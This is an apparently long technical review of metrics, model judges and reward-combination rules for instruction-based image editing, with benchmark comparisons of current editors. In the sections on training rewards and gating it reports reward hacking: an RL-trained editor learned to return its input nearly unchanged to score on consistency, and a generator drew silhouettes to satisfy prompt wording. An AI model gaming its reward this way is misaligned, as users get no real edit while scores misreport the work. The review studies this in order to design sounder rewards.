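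When a dataset has no target caption, some evaluators use the instruction instead. This can give a failed edit a higher score than a successful one, because CLIP tends to match the words "remove the sign" with a picture that still has a sign.

*Directional CLIP similarity* tries to score the change itself. It needs a caption for the source as well as one for the target, and compares the direction in which the picture moved with the direction in which the text moved:

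$$\mathrm{CLIP}_{\mathrm{dir}}=\cos\left(E(I_{\mathrm{out}})-E(I_{\mathrm{src}}),\;E(T_{\mathrm{target}})-E(T_{\mathrm{src}})\right) .$$

Directional similarity is the cosine between the change in image embeddings and the change in caption embeddings. Zang and colleagues call it arguably the most critical metric for instruction-based editing. If the output is an exact copy of the input, the image change is zero and the cosine is undefined. If the output is a near-copy, the direction of the image change comes mostly from noise, so the score tends to be near zero. The metric therefore improves on caption similarity by not rewarding a model for leaving the image almost unchanged.

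However, the measure has two defects. A cosine depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their length, so a faint edit in the right direction can score as well as a complete one. Over-editing also lowers the score little as long as the picture moves toward the target text. Kim and colleagues found that the measure scored a picture generated from scratch higher than the correct edit in 63% of the 100 cases in one dataset and 35% of the 1,053 in another. They also found that the parts of the picture contributing to the score were often regions the edit had not changed.

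Their own measure, AugCLIP, scores an output by its similarity to an estimated ideal edit, one that changes the source as little as possible. GPT-4V lists visual attributes of the source and of the target, and the evaluator finds the boundary in CLIP's vector space that best separates the two lists. The ideal edit is the source's vector plus the shortest step that crosses this boundary. In the same kind of three-image test, AugCLIP chose the good edit in 57% and 89% of cases, compared with 35% and 60% for directional similarity. Its agreement with human preferences was also higher on two of three datasets, but it tied with plain CLIP-I on the third. Each survey had fewer than 40 questions.

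### Asking questions about the output

A vision-language model can check an edit more directly by answering a question about it. *GIE-Bench* pairs the instruction "change the color of the mug to red" with a question about the mug's color and the choices black, green, red and blue. GPT-4o answers from the edited image, usually without the source image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones. When Gemini 2 Flash answered instead, the score for GPT-Image-1's edits fell only from 85.0% to 82.4%.

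Qian and colleagues also ran the questions on the unedited originals, which scored 17%. Guessing among two to five options would score at least 20%. The originals score lower because they still show what was there before the edit, such as a black mug, which points to a wrong answer. Few other measures distinguish an unedited copy from a real edit this clearly.

Questions about an edited image cover only what their writers thought to ask. If they ask only whether the mug is red, an output that also changes the table passes, so *GIE-Bench* reports preservation of the rest of the image separately.

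### A metric that separates regions

Li, Xu and colleagues propose a metric, BPM, that combines several of these ideas. A language model identifies from the instruction which object should change, what object should result, and whether its size or position should change. Detection and segmentation models then find these objects in the original and edited images. BPM then applies four checks.

- **Position:** 1 if the object's box has moved as instructed, or stayed put if no move was requested, and 0 otherwise.
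- **Size:** 1 if the object's area has grown, shrunk or stayed the same as instructed, and 0 otherwise.
- **Content:** directional CLIP similarity, computed only on crops around the object and with the object's name in place of a full caption.
- **Preservation:** one minus the pixel distance outside the union of the two masks.

The total score is a weighted sum. In the three-image test, BPM gave the highest score to the good edit in 87% of cases, the noisy source in 12% and the new picture in 1%. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o, when asked simply to score each edit, were 78%, 8% and 14%.

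The second test used pairs of edits made from the same source and instruction. Three people rated the edits, and the researchers counted how often each metric's ranking matched the raters'. For local edits, BPM matched in 80% of pairs, GPT-4o in 75%, plain pixel distance in 70% and caption similarity in 45%, which is below chance. For global edits, caption similarity rose to 82%, just below BPM's 83%.

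Plain pixel distance agreed with people in 70% of pairs, even though it nearly always gives a copy the better score. This is probably because the editors tested were early systems such as InstructPix2Pix and DALL-E 2, which often damaged the picture so badly that the less damaged output was usually the better one. The same measure would do much worse on editors that often return near-copies, because a metric's agreement with people depends on the kinds of failure in the outputs being compared.

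BPM also agreed with the raters more often on preservation alone (76% to 89% of pairs, depending on which two editors were compared) than on content alone (58% to 67%). Cropping to the object improves directional similarity but does not make it a reliable test of whether the editor did what the user asked.

### What a copy scores

A quick way to understand any of these measures is to have it score the unedited source as if it were an edit. The middle column of the table follows from the measures' definitions, except for the *GIE-Bench* figure, which Qian and colleagues measured. The last column comes from the three-image test by Li, Xu and colleagues, where the near-copy was the source with added noise.

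| Measure | Score of an exact copy | Noisy copy ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| MSE; PSNR | 0; infinite (both perfect) | 83% |
| SSIM | 1 (perfect) | – |
| LPIPS | 0 (perfect) | 100% |
| CLIP-I | 1 (perfect) | 87% |
| DINO-I | 1 (perfect) | 98% |
| Any of these outside a mask | Perfect | – |
| Similarity to a target caption | Same as the source's, often close to a good edit's | 4% |
| Directional CLIP similarity | Undefined; near 0 for a near-copy | – |
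| *GIE-Bench* questions | 17% correct | – |
| BPM | Full marks for preservation, near 0 for content | 12% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Low, if it notices | 8% |

For a color change, BPM also gives an exact copy of the input full marks for size and position, since neither was supposed to change. Only the weakest of the four checks can then detect that the color didn't change.

A model judge that scores preservation separately from instruction following is supposed to give a high preservation score to an unchanged copy of the input. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* instructs the judge to give 5 out of 5 for consistency when the editor ignored the request but left the object identical to the source. This is sensible, because a judge that lowered both scores for a missed edit would no longer be measuring preservation separately. But it makes a preservation score meaningless without the instruction-following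 score.

In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a training run had taught an editor to return its input nearly unchanged. On GEdit-Bench, where a model judge scores edits out of 10, training lowered the editor's instruction-following score from 8.15 to 0.94. Its image-quality score rose from 7.86 to 8.71, since near-copies of real photographs look good.

### How reliable model judges are

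Unlike pixel formulas, model judges can take in the instruction, the source and the output together. To test how well they do this, Zhao and colleagues had human experts score edits from 1 to 5 for the FIRM-Bench benchmark, 301 of them for execution and 256 for consistency. They then measured how far each judge's scores were from the experts' on average. They also trained their own judge, FIRM-Edit-8B, to score edits.

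| Judge | Mean error, execution | Mean error, consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 1.16 |
| *Answering 4 every time* | *0.95* | *0.76* |

The last row is calculated from the benchmark's published counts of human scores. On execution, every judge in the table does much better than a constant answer, which gives every example the same score. On consistency, three of the five do worse than a constant answer, and FIRM-Edit-8B does only slightly better. This is partly because 4 is a fairly safe guess. Zhao and colleagues set out to balance the scores, but only 18 of the 256 consistency examples received a 1 or a 2. Even so, an average error above 1 on a five-point scale means that these judges often could not distinguish a clean edit from one with several unwanted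 changes.

Consistency is harder to judge than execution because an unwanted change can be anywhere in the picture. To check execution, a judge only has to inspect the change that the instruction specifies.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that when vision-language models grade an edit, they miss details that they can report when asked only to compare two images. Their *difference-first* method therefore splits grading into two steps. In the first, a model receives the source and the output, without the instruction, and describes what differs. One prompt asks for the obvious differences and another for details, including the number, shape, texture and position of objects. The second step supplies this description along with both images and the instruction, and asks for a score.

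Listing the differences before scoring forces a search of the whole picture, whereas a model that has to score immediately can stop after checking the requested object. The model that writes the list also never sees the instruction, so the instruction can't bias which differences it reports. Scoring then mostly requires reading the list and sorting the differences into requested and unrequested ones.

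The evidence for the method is encouraging but indirect. Zhao and colleagues used it to label about 370,000 training examples, then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on them to produce FIRM-Edit-8B. The error on consistency fell from 1.12 to 0.73. FIRM-Edit-8B gives its scores without a separate description, so the gain reflects both better labels and much more training.

Even a judge that sees every change won't penalize those the scoring rules tell it to ignore. The consistency scale used here counts unintended changes, from 5 for none and 4 for one significant or up to two minor ones, down to 1 for a picture that is almost entirely different. It rightly exempts revealed backgrounds and physical consequences such as moved shadows, but it also exempts small differences in color temperature, lighting and sharpness. For the street photograph whose third version had warmer light and a narrower nose, the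 score would drop by perhaps one point for the nose and not at all for the light.

### Choosing the better-preserved of two edits

An average error doesn't show whether a judge can rank edits, and training and model comparison mostly require ranking. *PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tests ranking with pairs of edits that people had scored for preservation. A judge is right about a pair if it gives the higher score to the edit that people preferred, or nearly equal scores if people saw a tie. The figures are the percentages of pairs judged correctly on three benchmarks, with the paper's own two judges at the bottom.

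| Judge | EditReward-Bench | EditReward-Compass | EBench-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.8 | 39.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.0 | 68.9 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.8 | 58.0 | 70.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3 | 73.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.0 | 81.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.7 | 79.7 | 77.9 |
| EditScore-7B | 59.1 | 53.2 | 64.4 |
| EditScore-72B | 58.6 | 58.2 | 64.2 |
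| FIRM-Edit-8B | 53.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6 | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7 | 84.6 | 80.7 |

A judge that uses only a few different scores will often give two edits the same one, and each such tie counts as an error if people preferred one of the edits. Its accuracy can therefore fall below 50% even if it doesn't favor the worse edit. Qwen3.5-9B's 40% more likely means that it can't distinguish the edits.

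FIRM-Edit-8B had the second-lowest consistency error on FIRM-Bench among the judges listed earlier, but here it is right only slightly more than half the time. This fits with its narrow lead over always giving the same answer. A judge's scores can be close to the human average even if it can't reliably identify which of two images is more faithful to the source.

Training for this task matters more than size alone. EditScore-72B is no better than EditScore-7B on two of the three benchmarks, and the 9-billion-parameter PreserveReward beats Qwen3.5-397B on all three. Li, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 12,000 scored edits. Learning from the scores alone raised its accuracy on EditReward-Bench from 39.8% to 67.3%.

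Most of the remaining gain, which brought accuracy to 80.6%, came from showing the model which parts of the images to compare. During training, two copies of the model acted as teachers with extra evidence. One received only matching close-ups from the source and the output, and the other received the close-ups and the full images. The student was given just the full images and learned to reproduce the teachers' predictions. Accuracy reached 72.4% with only the close-up teacher and 73.5% with only the other. The close-up teacher was ahead on changes to the scene, by 78.2% to 75.0%, and behind on changes of appearance, by 72.5% to 78.5%. Both kinds of view clearly help, but it is too simple to say that close-ups capture fine detail and full images capture layout, since that would lead one to expect the opposite pattern.

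Even the best judge in the table gets between one pair in seven and one pair in five wrong. Averaging over hundreds of edits cancels errors that affect all editors equally, so a large gap between two systems is still credible, but it doesn't correct for a kind of mistake that judges consistently miss. When Zhao and colleagues trained an editor against different judges, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL models gave consistently higher scores than FIRM-Edit-8B, which they attributed to the general models missing small changes. Such a judge gives inflated scores to editors that make many small, unrequested changes.

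## Turning two scores into one

A benchmark needs a single number to rank editors, and reinforcement learning needs one to reward each attempt. The designer of that number must decide whether a high score on one aim can make up for a low score on the other. If good preservation can make up for a missed edit, a model can earn a decent score by returning its input unchanged. If nothing can, a model that misses the edit gets the same score whether it leaves the photograph untouched or ruins it.

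Let $e$ be execution and $c$ be consistency, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Most benchmarks and rewards combine them by one of four rules, or by a mixture of these. A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. The *minimum* keeps only the lower score. The *geometric mean* is the square root of the scores' product. The *gated product* multiplies execution by an expression that includes consistency, so preservation raises the combined score only in proportion to how much of the edit the model carried out.

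### What each rule lets a model trade

Each rule implies an exchange rate, which is the amount of extra consistency that makes up for losing a little execution, per unit lost. For a combined score $R$, it is the ratio of two slopes:

$$\text{exchange rate}=\frac{\partial R/\partial e}{\partial R/\partial c}.$$

The table gives this rate for each rule, along with the scores of two outputs for the instruction "remove the sign". The first output is an unchanged copy of the input, with execution 0 and consistency 1. The second is an imperfect edit that removes the painted panel but leaves the pole and alters much of the street, with execution 0.5 and consistency 0.4.

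| Rule | Formula | Exchange rate | Copy | Imperfect edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | $0.5e+0.5c$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Weighted sum | $0.6e+0.4c$ | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | $\min(e,c)$ | 0 if $c$ is lower, unlimited if $e$ is lower | 0 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean | $\sqrt{ec}$ | $c/e$ | 0 | 0.45 |
| Gated product | $e\,(0.6+0.4c)$ | $(1.5+c)/e$ | 0 | 0.38 |

The copy scores higher under the equal-weight sum because the real edit gained 0.5 in execution but lost 0.6 in consistency. Raising the weight on execution above about 0.55 reverses the order here. But with weights of 0.6 on execution and 0.4 on consistency, a weaker edit with execution 0.3 and consistency 0.4 scores 0.34, still below the copy's 0.40. As long as consistency has any weight of its own, some real edits will score below a copy.

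Under the minimum, the copy scores zero, but improvements to whichever score is higher are ignored. Removing the pole as well would not raise the imperfect edit's combined score, because its consistency of 0.4 is the lower of the two. The geometric mean would rise with that improvement. It depends on the product of the two scores, so if execution halves, consistency must double to keep the combined score the same. That is impossible when consistency is already above 0.5, since its maximum is 1, so near-copies score badly under the geometric mean.

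In the gated product, the bracket ranges from 0.6 to 1. Perfect preservation therefore adds $0.4e$ to the reward compared with no preservation, which is 0.4 for a complete edit, 0.2 for half an edit and nothing for a copy. A model that makes no edit can raise its reward only by starting to edit, even clumsily. If a copying model's execution rises from 0 to 0.1 while its consistency falls from 1 to 0.8, the gated reward rises from 0 to 0.09, but both weighted sums fall, one from 0.50 to 0.45 and the other from 0.40 to 0.38.

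Which score is outside the bracket also matters. Swapping the two scores produces $c\,(0.6+0.4e)$, which gives the copy 0.60 and the imperfect edit 0.32, a worse result than either sum.

### How VIEScore and GEdit-Bench combine their scores

Many editing benchmarks descend from a metric that Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, built for early image generators and editors. A vision-language model gives each edit four grades from 0 to 10. Two concern the instruction and the source: editing success and degree of over-editing. The second runs the opposite way from its name, with 10 for a minimal but effective edit and 0 for a completely different scene. The other two grades concern image quality and cover naturalness and freedom from artifacts. The overall score is

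$$O=\sqrt{\min(\text{success},\ \text{over-editing})\times\min(\text{naturalness},\ \text{artifacts})}.$$

The formula takes the lower grade in each pair, then the geometric mean of the two results. Ku and colleagues chose the lower grade to stress that an edit must meet every criterion. An edit with grades of 8 for success, 6 for over-editing, 9 for naturalness and 7 for artifacts scores $\sqrt{6\times7}$, or about 6.5. Raising its success grade to 10 would not change the score, because over-editing would still be the lower grade in that pair. A copy of the input that gets 0 for success scores 0 overall, even if it looks good.

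A copy of the source usually looks good, and the quality judge can't detect the copying because it receives only the output. Ku and colleagues withhold the source and the instruction because including them cut GPT-4V's correlation with human quality ratings on text-guided edits from 0.43 to 0.23.

GEdit-Bench, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Step1X-Edit*, applies this approach to 606 requests based on ones that real users posted online. The paper reports a semantic score, a quality score and an overall score "following VIEScore", but doesn't give the formula for the overall score. Of two software packages that run the benchmark, vLLM-Omni takes the geometric mean, which is the square root of semantics times quality, and EvalScope documents the same formula. Under VIEScore's rule, the semantic score is the lower of the scores for editing success and over-editing, so it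 already combines instruction following with preservation.

Human ratings don't always match the combined score. Liu and colleagues asked 55 participants to compare four systems. On the requests that all four had answered, participants rated Gemini 2 Flash highest, at 7.11, although its GEdit-Bench score of 6.48 was the lowest. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how well the system preserved people's identity. Participants rated it only third on the full set of requests, so the result is suggestive at most. Still, taking the minimum of the two grades could produce this kind of disagreement, because better preservation doesn't raise the combined score when editing success is the lower grade.

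Small changes to the rule can greatly change a copy's score. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026) includes a benchmark, MultiEditBench, that uses nearly the same grades but averages editing success and over-editing instead of taking the minimum. A copy graded 0 for success, 10 for over-editing and 9 for quality scores 0 under the VIEScore rule but $\sqrt{5\times9}$, or 6.7 out of 10, under the MultiEditBench rule. A strict judge might give the copy less than 10 for over-editing, since the prompt reserves that grade for an effective edit, but then protection against copying depends on how the judge interprets that wording.

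*CREval* (2026) combines instruction following, consistency and quality in a sum weighted 4:4:2. It selects this ratio from four candidates by comparing their results with human scores. A perfect copy of the input would still earn 60% of the points, all from consistency and quality. The comparison with human scores could reveal this weakness only if some of the scored outputs were copies.

The geometric mean rules out unedited copies only on a scale that starts at zero. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* grades from 1 to 5 and, for most tasks, uses a weighted geometric mean with exponents of 0.4 for following the instruction, 0.4 for consistency and 0.2 for quality. A copy with grades of 1, 5 and 5 would score 2.6, close to the 2.69 that the best open-weight editor averaged on the benchmark's English instructions. The benchmark prevents this by making any score of 1 or lower the overall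 score.

The check prevents an editor from getting a middling score when it fails to follow the instruction. On visual puzzles with Chinese instructions, FLUX.1 Kontext averaged 1.01 for following the instruction, 4.43 for consistency and 4.85 for quality, much as if it had returned most of the pictures untouched. A plain average of those figures is 3.4 out of 5. But with the check, if the judge raises the instruction grade from 1 to 2 and the other two grades are perfect, the overall score jumps from 1 to 3.5, so an editor that barely begins each edit can still do well.

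### What happened when an editor trained on each rule

The rule for combining two scores affects only the ranking in a benchmark, but it changes the editor itself when the combined score is used as a training reward. Zhao and colleagues tested three rules in their FIRM project by training Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with reinforcement learning. Their judge, FIRM-Edit-8B, graded execution and consistency from 1 to 5, and they rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1. The editor made 16 attempts at each request. Another run used Edit-R1, a different group's reward, which is based on the probabilities that a general vision-language model assigns to its possible answers.

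| Reward | Semantic score | Image quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| $0.5e+0.5c$ | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| $0.6e+0.4c$ | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| $e\,(0.6+0.4c)$ | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |
| Edit-R1 | 4.08 | 5.05 | 4.06 | 2.75 |

Weighting the two scores equally caused the collapse into copying described in the previous section, but also produced the highest image quality in the table. Zhao and colleagues explain that the editor could raise its consistency score much more easily than its execution score.

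The overall score of 1.06 is more informative about this collapse than the two averages are. The geometric mean of the average semantic score (0.94) and the average quality score (8.71) is 2.9, but the benchmark combines the two scores for each edit before averaging, so any edit with a semantic score of zero gets zero overall. If quality was about the same throughout, the published figures fit an editor that scored about 7 for semantics on one request in seven and zero on the rest. The editor had probably stopped editing in most cases but still edited fairly well in a few.

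The 0.6/0.4 weights helped a great deal but left the editor worse than before training. Zhao and colleagues write in the main text that the new weights only slightly reduce the copying, but in an appendix that the editor carries out more of the instruction and now neglects consistency. Both could be true of different requests, since a fixed weight can be too low for a hard edit and too high for an easy one. We can't tell from the semantic score which problem occurred, because missed edits and heavy over-editing both lower it.

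Only the gated product improved on the base model, by 0.30 points. Most of that gain came from image quality, which rose by 0.34 although the reward didn't include it. The semantic score rose by just 0.10. With a different judge, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B, the semantic score fell from 8.15 to 8.04, but the overall score still rose to 7.69 because quality had improved. A geometric mean discourages extreme trades such as copying, but it still allows small ones like this.

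With Edit-R1, semantics and quality both fell steeply, so the editor was damaging pictures rather than copying them. Zhao and colleagues blame noisy reward signals, but the reward can evidently work. The published UniWorld-Qwen-Image-Edit was trained with the same reward and scores 7.76 on GEdit-Bench and 4.48 on ImgEdit, slightly above the gated product's 4.42. Zhao and colleagues trained on 2,400 samples, compared with about 27,000 for the published model, and their settings may have suited Edit-R1 badly.

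That mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the other rows too, since the table gives one result per rule and doesn't show the spread across repeated runs. The collapse under equal weights is still credible, because the arithmetic predicts it and Wu and colleagues got the same outcome in *CoCoEdit* with a different measure of preservation. It is much less certain that the gated product is better than other rules that give copies a score of zero, because the experiment didn't include the minimum or the geometric mean.

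Other work suggests that an editor can also be trained with the geometric mean without collapse. *EditScore* (2025) trained the editor OmniGen2 with a VIEScore-style reward, the geometric mean of semantics and quality. With the best of its judges, the GEdit-Bench score rose from 6.28 to 6.89 and the semantic score from 6.72 to 7.27. On a separate set of edits, DINO similarity to the source rose from 0.82 to 0.86. The higher semantic score makes it unlikely that similarity rose just because the editor copied more of the source. However, the benchmark and the reward share a formula, so some of the gain may come from fitting the scoring rule.

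### The case against gating

Gating can under-reward preservation when the requested change is easy. Suppose the instruction is to make a jacket red. One attempt colors the jacket perfectly but also changes the person's face, so it scores 1 for execution and 0.5 for consistency. A second attempt misses part of a sleeve but changes nothing else, so it scores 0.75 for execution and 1 for consistency. The gated product ranks the first attempt higher, by 0.80 to 0.75, while the equal-weight sum ranks the second higher, by 0.88 to 0.75, as many users would.

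If every attempt gets full marks for execution, only consistency separates them, and the reward works as intended. But judges make errors, and the formula gives errors in the execution grade more weight than errors in the consistency grade. FIRM-Edit-8B's execution grades were off by 0.53 of a grade on average. Near the top of both scales, an error of that size changes the reward as much as losing 1.3 grades of consistency would. A random grading error can therefore affect the reward more than a significant unwanted change does.

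An execution judge does more harm when it misses an edit altogether. Ku and colleagues found that the judges of their time often rated two images as identical when the edit was small, even though people could see that it had succeeded. If the judge gives such an edit 0 for execution and 1 for consistency, the equal-weight sum is still 0.50, but the gated product is 0. Training on the gated product would therefore favor larger, more conspicuous changes over precise ones and encourage over-editing. However, judges tend to grade execution more accurately than consistency, so gating on consistency instead would be less reliable, and a model could pass that gate by copying the input.

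The gated product also can't rank failed edits. When no attempt carries out any of the instruction, an untouched photograph and a ruined one both score zero, although any user would prefer the untouched one. The minimum and the geometric mean have the same defect. None of these rules rewards an editor for leaving the picture intact when a request is beyond its ability.

Changing the numbers inside the bracket can reduce the first of these problems. Zhao and colleagues did this for a related task, generating images from text alone. When they rewarded only instruction following, the model answered short prompts with black silhouettes of the requested objects, which satisfied the wording. They fixed this by multiplying instruction following by $0.4+0.6\times\text{quality}$, which gives the second score more weight than the editing rule does. Applied to editing, with consistency in place of quality,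 these numbers would rank the jacket with the unfinished sleeve (0.75) above the altered face (0.70), and a copy of the input would still score zero.

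## How current systems score, in one edit and over several

The most useful benchmarks for comparing editors report separate scores for instruction following and preservation, because a combined score doesn't show which failure lowered it. Three benchmarks from 2026 report both scores for many of the same editors.

*MTEdit* (October 2026) tests chains of eight edits, and the first edit in each chain serves as a single-edit test. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, acting as judge, grades 100 of these first edits from 0 to 10 on preserving the input and on following the instruction. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (May 2026) grades 29 editors from 1 to 5 on 36 kinds of task. The table shows its results for English instructions that ask for general edits, such as removing or resizing an object.

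*GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,200 requests modeled on ones that people posted on sites such as Reddit and X. Judge models compare two editors' outputs for the same request and choose the better one, because Jiang and colleagues found that judges agree with people more often this way than when they grade outputs one at a time. The wins and losses become Elo ratings, which average about 1,000 here. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. GPT-4o judged instruction following, and a smaller model trained for the purpose judged preservation. The smaller model agreed with human experts on 82% of test pairs, compared with 77% for GPT-5.1.

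Each cell gives instruction following first and preservation second.

| Editor | October 2026 (of 10) | May 2026 (of 5) | March 2026 (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 9.75 / 9.79 | 4.76 / 4.70 | 1,126 / 1,108 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 9.65 / 9.58 | 4.79 / 4.54 | – |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 9.02 / 8.72 | – | – |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | – | – | 1,260 / 846 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite (ByteDance) | 9.73 / 9.60 | – | – |
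| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | – | 4.66 / 4.36 | 1,111 / 1,030 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 (Alibaba) | 9.30 / 9.43 | 4.61 / 4.39 | 1,095 / 972 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B (Black Forest Labs) | 9.09 / 9.19 | – | 1,083 / 1,019 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext (Black Forest Labs) | 8.29 / 8.77 | 3.53 / 2.98 | 849 / 840 |
| Bagel | 8.69 / 9.14 | 3.60 / 3.79 | 820 / 987 |
| GLM-Image | – | – | 787 / 1,109 |

The newest model in the table, GPT Image 2, came out in April 2026, so later models may well do better. The top few editors also can't be ranked by their October scores, which are too close to the maximum and based on too few images.

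Nano Banana Pro is at or near the top on both aims in all three columns. OpenAI's editors have been weak on preservation across three generations and three different measures. GPT Image 1.5 led on instruction following by 134 points but came 15th of 16 on preservation. In the October test, GPT Image 2 preserved the picture less well than the other closed models, and slightly less well than FLUX.1 Kontext, a much weaker editor. In GIE-Bench (May 2025), GPT-Image-1 came first in instruction following, but Qian and colleagues reported that it changed background textures, shifted the lighting and distorted objects near the edge of the picture.

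GLM-Image preserves the input better than GPT Image 1.5 but follows instructions less well. Under the standard Elo formula, GPT Image 1.5 would win about 94% of comparisons between the two on instruction following and lose about 82% on preservation. Jiang and colleagues call this an "under-editing" trap, because GLM-Image scores well on preservation partly by making few changes.

### Harder requests and smaller objects

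On general edits, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, whose weights anyone can download, performs about as well as Seedream 4.5. It does much worse than Nano Banana Pro when the editor has to work out what the result should be. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* includes requests that depend on knowledge of, say, chemistry or the rules of a game. On these, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored 2.33 for instruction following and 3.56 for preservation, while Nano Banana Pro scored 4.33 and 4.49. On visual puzzles, such as marking the best path through a diagram, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511's scores fell to 1.26 and 2.53. It failed to solve the puzzles and also damaged the pictures, so a hard request can worsen both instruction following and preservation.

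Models have similar trouble with small objects. *DLEBench* (2026) has 1,889 edits to objects that mostly cover less than 1% of the picture, such as one passer-by's scarf. It adapts existing question sets about tiny details. For a question about the color of a scarf, it turns one of the wrong answers into an instruction to change the scarf to that color. People drew a box around each target so that the model judge could check a close-up of it for instruction following and the rest of the picture for preservation. Both grades run from 1 to 4, and the benchmark converts them to a 100-point scale.

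Gemini 3 Pro did best of ten editors, with 49 for instruction following and about 82 for preservation. GPT-Image-1 scored 45 and 35, and Bagel-Think, a version of Bagel that reasons before it edits, scored 36 and 86. *DLEBench* attributes the difference in preservation to what the editors did when they couldn't find the target. GPT-Image-1 tended to change something else, whereas Bagel-Think more often left the picture alone. Among the other editors, Step1X-Edit often found the right object but changed too much of it.

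The benchmark averages the two grades, so an untouched copy would score 50. Seven of the ten editors scored below that. GPT-Image-1 averaged 40 and Bagel-Think 61, even though GPT-Image-1 carried out more of the requests. When the target is a tiny object in a busy photograph, many users would prefer no edit to a wrong one, but they would still need another way to make the change.

The scores above all come from model judges. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human grades while building *Omni IIE Bench*. They made reference edits with Google's original Nano Banana, released in August 2025 and a leading editor that year, and had people grade each one from 1 to 3 on instruction following, realism, background preservation and overall satisfaction. An edit passed only if it got full marks on all four, and only 51% of the 4,800 single edits did. Some of the rejected edits may have had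 poor instructions, since GPT-4o wrote the instructions.

### Whether the aims conflict or the models just differ

Wu and colleagues argue in *CoCoEdit* (2026) that preserving the input conflicts with following the instruction. They added masks to two existing benchmarks, GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench, and corrected the faulty masks by hand. They left out edits with no clear region, such as style changes. They then rescored several editors, this time measuring preservation outside the masks. The table shows the five editors that had no extra training. The editing scores come from a model judge and cover image quality as well as instruction following.

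| Editor | GEdit-Bench score (of 10) | PSNR outside mask | LPIPS (lower is better) | ImgEdit-Bench score (of 5) | PSNR outside mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 7.56 | 19.5 dB | 0.185 | 3.70 | 17.6 dB |
| Step1X-Edit | 7.38 | 21.6 dB | 0.189 | 3.57 | 16.5 dB |
| Bagel | 6.94 | 20.8 dB | 0.203 | 3.12 | 20.1 dB |
| OmniGen2 | 6.41 | 21.1 dB | 0.197 | 3.24 | 17.5 dB |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.29 | 24.2 dB | 0.150 | 3.43 | 19.6 dB |

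Of the five editors compared on GEdit-Bench, Qwen-Image-Edit has the highest editing score and the lowest PSNR, while the lowest-scoring editor has the highest PSNR. Wu and colleagues call this a "clear conflict", but the pattern depends heavily on those two models. On the same benchmark, Step1X-Edit beats both Bagel and OmniGen2 on editing score and PSNR. On ImgEdit-Bench, Qwen-Image-Edit beats Step1X-Edit and OmniGen2 on both. The result also depends on how preservation is measured. By LPIPS, Qwen-Image-Edit ranks second of the five at preserving the GEdit-Bench images.

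Other benchmarks reverse the order of the two models at the extremes. Jiang and colleagues rate the same version of Qwen-Image-Edit well above FLUX.1 Kontext on preservation, at 955 to 840, possibly because a judge also notices damage to the edited object itself, which a mask excludes from the score.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the order also flips between two studies that used the same formula. Ma, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing*, measured SSIM outside a mask and got 0.71 for Qwen's editor and 0.53 for FLUX.1 Kontext. *CoCoEdit* reports 0.66 and 0.83. The two groups used different pictures and may have used different versions of Qwen's editor. They may also have resized the outputs differently, and a shift of a few pixels is enough to lower SSIM. Whatever the cause, these two models are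 weak evidence for or against a trade-off.

The conflict between following the instruction and preserving the input disappears when more editors are compared. Across the 16 editors in *GEditBench v2*, the two Elo ratings are almost uncorrelated (about −0.05). Across the 29 editors in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass*, the two scores on general edits have a correlation of about 0.84, so the editors that follow instructions best also tend to preserve the most.

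This doesn't rule out a trade-off within each model, since a model can do better than others on both aims even if improving its result on one would worsen the other. The comparison between models does show that strong preservation doesn't require weak editing. Nano Banana Pro's preservation rating of 1,108 is practically the same as GLM-Image's 1,109, and its rating for instruction following is 339 points higher.

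To find a trade-off within a single model, researchers have to vary something other than the model. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* happens to contain a rough experiment of this kind, because it gave most editors the same tasks in English and Chinese. FLUX.1 Kontext understands Chinese poorly. In all five categories it attempted, it followed Chinese instructions less well than English ones and preserved more of the input.

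| Category | Following, English → Chinese | Preservation, English → Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| General | 3.53 → 1.47 | 2.98 → 3.05 |
| Movement and interaction | 2.41 → 1.35 | 2.93 → 3.02 |
| World knowledge | 1.65 → 1.29 | 3.22 → 3.33 |
| Visual puzzles | 1.27 → 1.01 | 3.98 → 4.43 |
| Several edits at once | 2.41 → 1.16 | 2.32 → 2.93 |

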